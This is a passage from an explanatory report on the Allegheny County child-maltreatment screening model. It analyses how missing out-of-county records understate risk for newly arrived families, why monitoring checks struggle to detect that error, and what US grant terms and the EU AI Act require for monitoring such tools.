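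The problem can also carry over into later versions of a model. When a falsely low score contributes to the office's decision to close a referral, the case has no label, so the developers leave it out of the next training set. The only newcomers left in that set are those whom staff investigated despite the low score.

Families who leave the county cause a different error, because the data record their outcomes incorrectly instead of omitting them. Suppose courts remove children from 20 of 100 newly arrived families within two years, but five of the 20 have moved to a third state before the removal. Allegheny's data would show 15 removals and wrongly indicate that the other five families kept their children. A model trained on these data would learn a risk of 15 percent instead of 20, and a test on them would count low scores for those five families as correct predictions. Vaithianathan and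 colleagues describe no adjustment for children who left the county during the two years.

Statisticians usually handle families that leave the county with a method called censoring, which follows each person only until they leave and treats later outcomes as unknown. The county would need to know when families left, and many do not report it. Standard censoring also assumes that leaving is unrelated to risk, which is doubtful if some families leave because of an investigation. Families that have moved recently are probably more likely than others to move again, so the county's data may lack both the earlier history and the later outcomes of newcomers.

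### What hospital records add

The developers knew that removal from home partly measures what agencies and courts do, so they compared the scores with records from UPMC Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh, which treats most of the county's children. The comparison covered all 82,211 records, including those that staff never investigated. Because a child with a broken arm goes to the hospital whether or not a screener closed the referral, this comparison avoids part of the selective-labels problem.

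The table shows the odds of a hospital visit after a referral in Version 2's high-risk category, relative to the odds after other referrals. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference.

| Reason for visit | All children | Black children | Other children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1.73 | 1.41 | 1.89 |
| Abusive injury | 1.46 | 1.23 | 1.60 |
| Suicide or self-harm | 1.71 | 1.30 | 2.23 |
| Cancer | 1.23 | 0.90 | 1.68 |

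The developers included cancer as a placebo test because a maltreatment score should not predict it. Vaithianathan and colleagues saw no strong correlation, and the ratio for all children is statistically compatible with 1. But for children who were not Black, the ratio for cancer was 1.68, slightly higher than the ratio for abusive injury, and the confidence interval excludes 1. This may be chance. It may also be that families who stay in the county for years have both fuller county records and more visits to the local hospital. In that case, part of the link between scores and injuries would come from how completely the records cover a family rather than from risk.

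The developers also looked at deaths and near-deaths. Each additional point on the Version 2 scale was associated with about 0.074 more of these events per 1,000 children, or roughly 1.4 more per 1,000 at a score of 20 than at a score of 1. They counted only events more than 50 days after the referral, which left out children who died in the first weeks.

FREOPP recommends this kind of validation, and it is good evidence that children with high scores are in more danger on average. It is much weaker evidence that any particular low-scoring child is safe, because hunger and dirty clothes seldom lead to a hospital visit, and a child who has left Pittsburgh will visit a hospital elsewhere. The published results also do not separate newcomers from residents. If the county recorded arrival dates, it could compare injury rates among low-scoring children in the two groups without waiting for investigations,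 but the comparison would take years because serious injuries are rare.

### How many cases it takes to notice

An agency can also compare predicted and observed removals after it starts using a model. In the invented example, newcomers make up 5 percent of the 2,000 referrals with an empty record, and the model's prediction of 5.75 percent matches the removal rate for all 2,000. As long as the newcomers' share holds steady, this comparison shows no problem.

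Now suppose that newcomers double to 10 percent of these referrals. Courts remove children in 90 of the 1,800 residents' cases and 40 of the 200 newcomers' cases, so the observed rate rises to 130 out of 2,000, or 6.5 percent. The standard error, which measures how much such a rate typically varies by chance, is

√(0.0575 × 0.9425 / 2,000) ≈ 0.52 percentage points

The rise of 0.75 points is about one and a half standard errors. Analysts commonly look into a difference only when it exceeds two, because smaller ones often arise by chance. Under that rule, the check would detect the doubling only about 30 percent of the time. To detect it 80 percent of the time, the county would need nearly 8,000 referrals with an empty record and a known outcome, or about two thirds of all the neglect-type referrals it received in 2017.

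Recording the arrival date makes the same error obvious. Among the original 100 newcomers, the model predicts about 6 removals and courts order 20. If the prediction were right, 20 or more removals would happen by chance less than once in 100,000 tries. The county could run this check without changing the model or the scores anyone sees.

But the county would learn all 100 outcomes only if it investigated all 100 families. The next table assumes that it investigates 30.

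| Newcomers with a known outcome | Removals predicted | Removals observed |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 5.8 | 20 |
| 30, chosen without regard to risk | 1.7 | 6 |
| 30, including few of the children at risk | 1.7 | 3 |
| 30, including most of the children at risk | 1.7 | 15 |

In the second row, the gap is still suspicious, but with so few cases it could more easily be due to chance. If the county set its alert at five or more removals, it would miss the problem about one time in four. In the third row, screeners have judged referrals by how alarming each call sounded and closed most of those with a serious history. Three removals where the model predicts about two would attract no attention, and the other 17 children would never appear as errors.

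The last row shows a different distortion. If screeners ask where each family used to live and investigate the right families, half of their investigations end in removal, which makes the model's error look larger than it is. The clearest evidence against the model would therefore come from offices whose staff are good at catching misleading scores, and very little would come from offices whose staff trust the scores.

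The county must also wait two years for each outcome. It could track removals within 90 days as an earlier sign, but these followed about 9 percent of investigations of neglect-type referrals under Version 1, so there might be only two or three among 30 investigated newcomers.

### A monitoring scheme

Since no single check covers the whole problem, an agency would need to combine several.

| Check | What it can detect | What it misses |
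|---|---|---|
| Alerts on feature values and missing data | Broken queries, changed codes, a data source that stops | Gaps that were already in the training data |
| Error rates by record coverage | Understated risk for newcomers as a group | Closed referrals and families who leave |
| Review of a random sample of low scores | Histories in other states, even for closed referrals | Rare problems and histories that the other state has deleted |
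| Review of deaths and serious injuries | The worst failures, whatever staff decided | Less severe harm, and how common the error is |
| Logged overrides and staff feedback | Cases in which staff noticed something | Low scores that nobody questioned |

Alerts on feature values compare the data entering the model now with the data used to train it. Each month, a program can calculate the share of referrals with a zero or missing value for each feature and notify an analyst if that share changes too much. If a query broke and returned zero earlier referrals for every child, the share of zeros might jump from 60 to 100 percent. But if newcomers doubled from 2 to 4 percent of all referrals, the share would rise only to about 60.8 percent, well within the normal variation for a county with about 980 neglect-type referrals a month.

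Making the alerts more sensitive would cause too many false alarms. Version 2 has 126 features, so if each feature's monthly alert went off by chance 5 percent of the time, analysts would get about six false alarms a month.

The Allegheny County Department of Human Services found even this basic monitoring hard, and wrote in April 2019 that its initial quality checks "were not sufficient to properly monitor the AFST". County leaders had received monthly quality reports since the launch, yet the false-zero fault lasted about two and a half years. Behavioral health agencies had also changed how they defined and grouped diagnoses, so some features became much more or less common than in the data used to set the model's weights. Analysts had to find such changes by hand. The county concluded that it should have built automatic detection into the original design, and it was still developing an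 alert system when it published this account.

The design of the tool made errors slow to trace and correct. The developers had first asked for about 1,000 variables, many of them slight variations on one another, and each variable had its own script. An analyst who found a mistake in one calculation had to find every other variable with the same mistake and correct each one separately. The system also saved too few intermediate steps for staff to trace a value to its source. Compiling about six years of past referrals for research took almost two weeks of continuous computing.

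Testing on old cases also missed a problem that affected live ones. Before the launch, the researchers checked that the Data Warehouse gave the same scores as their own system for the same people. But the historical records were complete, while information about a new call first goes into temporary tables. The tool initially looked for some variables in the final tables, where the data would arrive only later. The county learned that it needed to know exactly what data exist at each stage of a referral. A similar check would compare the score a screener saw with the score the tool gives a few weeks later, when the records are complete. It would not help with the newly arrived family, because their county record would still be empty.

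The most direct way to find histories held elsewhere is to review low-scoring referrals. Each month, the agency would draw a random sample of them, including closed ones, and have an experienced reviewer find out where each family had lived and request its records. The sample has to be random because staff would tend to pick cases that already worry them.

A simple random sample of low-scoring referrals would contain few newcomers. If newcomers account for 5 percent of these referrals and half of them have a serious history elsewhere, a sample of 100 would include, on average, five newcomers and two or three such histories. About one sample in 12 would include no such histories. A sample of 50 newcomers and 50 residents would include about 25. Analysts could then weight the two groups by their true shares of low-scoring referrals to estimate the rate for all of them. Sampling the groups separately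 again requires the arrival date.

Finding an old record does not show that the child is in danger now. Only an investigation can lead to removal, the outcome the model predicts, and investigating randomly chosen families is hard to justify. At a risk of 5.75 percent, about 94 of every 100 families would be investigated without a removal. A less intrusive option is to randomize only the referrals on which supervisors are undecided. Those investigations would supply some of the missing labels, but not for families whose referrals staff were confident about closing.

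Reviews of deaths and serious injuries do not depend on the screening decision. Pennsylvania law already provides for reviews of certain child deaths and near-deaths, and a reviewer can reconstruct a family's whole history, including its years in other states. Chouldechova and colleagues report that such reviews in Allegheny County found many cases in which staff had closed several calls in a row, each decision defensible on its own. To learn about the tool as well, reviewers should record the score staff saw and calculate what it would have been with the missing records. The published accounts of the Illinois deaths do not include this step.

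Deaths and near-deaths among newcomers are too rare for the county to measure an error rate. If it received 235 referrals about newcomers a year and one in 1,000 were followed by a death or near-death, it would see about one case every four years. Reviewers also know the outcome, which can make the warning signs look clearer than they were at the time.

Logging overrides takes little extra work because staff are already making the decisions. Chouldechova and colleagues found that supervisors overrode nearly one in four mandatory screen-ins in the early data, that the rate varied between supervisors, and that many overrides were difficult to explain. They raised the possibility that the model's performance had declined and that the overrides were justified. The county cannot check this from a log that records only "override". It could add a specific reason, such as "recent arrival, history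 elsewhere unknown", and count how often staff use it.

The county also lets staff report scores that look wrong. In an early survey, nearly three quarters of screeners said they occasionally saw a score that seemed inaccurate, and another 11 percent said they often did. But a low score on an empty file does not look wrong, so few people would report it. A better signal may come from the ratings screeners entered before they saw the score. They rated risk and safety from 1 to 3, and Chouldechova and colleagues found no clear association between these ratings and the AFST score. An analyst could list every referral that a screener had rated dangerous and the tool had scored low, then check how many concerned newcomers.

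An agency has to monitor how its staff handle referrals as well as how the model performs. In late 2017, Allegheny's hotline was short of staff and had more calls than usual. Screeners stopped following the full procedure. Before running the AFST, they used the initial information to sort referrals into three piles: serious, possibly serious and probably not serious. A week or two later, some referrals in the last pile turned out to have high scores. Hotline managers did not report the change, and the county had no monitoring that would have revealed it. The county later wrote that "we were lucky to catch the issue at all". Supervisors now have tools to follow each referral through the process, and the county tracks how long staff take to run the first score and reach a decision.

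For a family with an empty file, the agency could use the same kind of tracking for the additional steps, counting how often screeners asked where a newcomer had lived, how often they requested records, and how many answers arrived before the decision. The agency would have these counts within weeks, while outcomes take years.

### What the law requires

As of December 2026, the clearest federal monitoring requirement applies only to agencies that accept a particular grant. The Children's Bureau's *Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare Demonstration Grants* (2026) requires every project to include a plan for continuously monitoring its model. The bureau expects the plan to explain how the agency will reexamine the weights of the model's variables, set and evaluate risk thresholds (including opportunities for staff to override them), and fit the model into existing practice. ACF awarded the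 grants to ten jurisdictions. Pennsylvania is not one of them, so the grant terms do not bind Allegheny County.

The list does not mention record coverage, so an agency could do everything on it without finding the error. If the agency refitted the model after newcomers had doubled to 10 percent of referrals with an empty record, the new model would predict 6.5 percent for every family with an empty record. That is further above the residents' 5 percent than before and still less than a third of the newcomers' 20 percent. Recalibration corrects the average prediction for families with identical records but cannot distinguish between those families.

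Other federal documents are less demanding. The key points of the March 2026 issue brief from the Administration for Children and Families promote predictive models but set no monitoring duties. The Children's Bureau has also issued guidance on predictive analytics for agencies' information systems. *Predictive analytics in child welfare*, an article from the policy research organization Mathematica, describes this guidance as encouraging agencies to consider how to proceed responsibly.

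The European Union's AI Act goes further, but the relevant rules are not yet in effect. Article 72 will require the provider of a high-risk AI system to collect and analyze data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, following a written monitoring plan. The monitoring will have to be proportionate to the system's risks. The provider will have to use the data, which may come from the agencies that use the system, to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements.

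The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, an amendment published in July 2026, sets the current dates. The high-risk rules apply from December 2, 2027, to systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act. The European Commission must publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan by September 2, 2027. A system in use before the rules apply is generally exempt until its design changes significantly, but high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, regardless. A Danish municipality that began using a high-risk system in early 2027 and left its design unchanged could have until August 2030 to comply.

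It is unclear whether a tool that screens reports of child maltreatment counts as high-risk. Annex III includes systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits and services. A model that decides which families receive voluntary support might fit that description, but an investigation is not a service that families apply for. If regulators or courts decide that hotline screening falls outside the list, Article 72 will not require anyone to monitor these tools, even after 2030.
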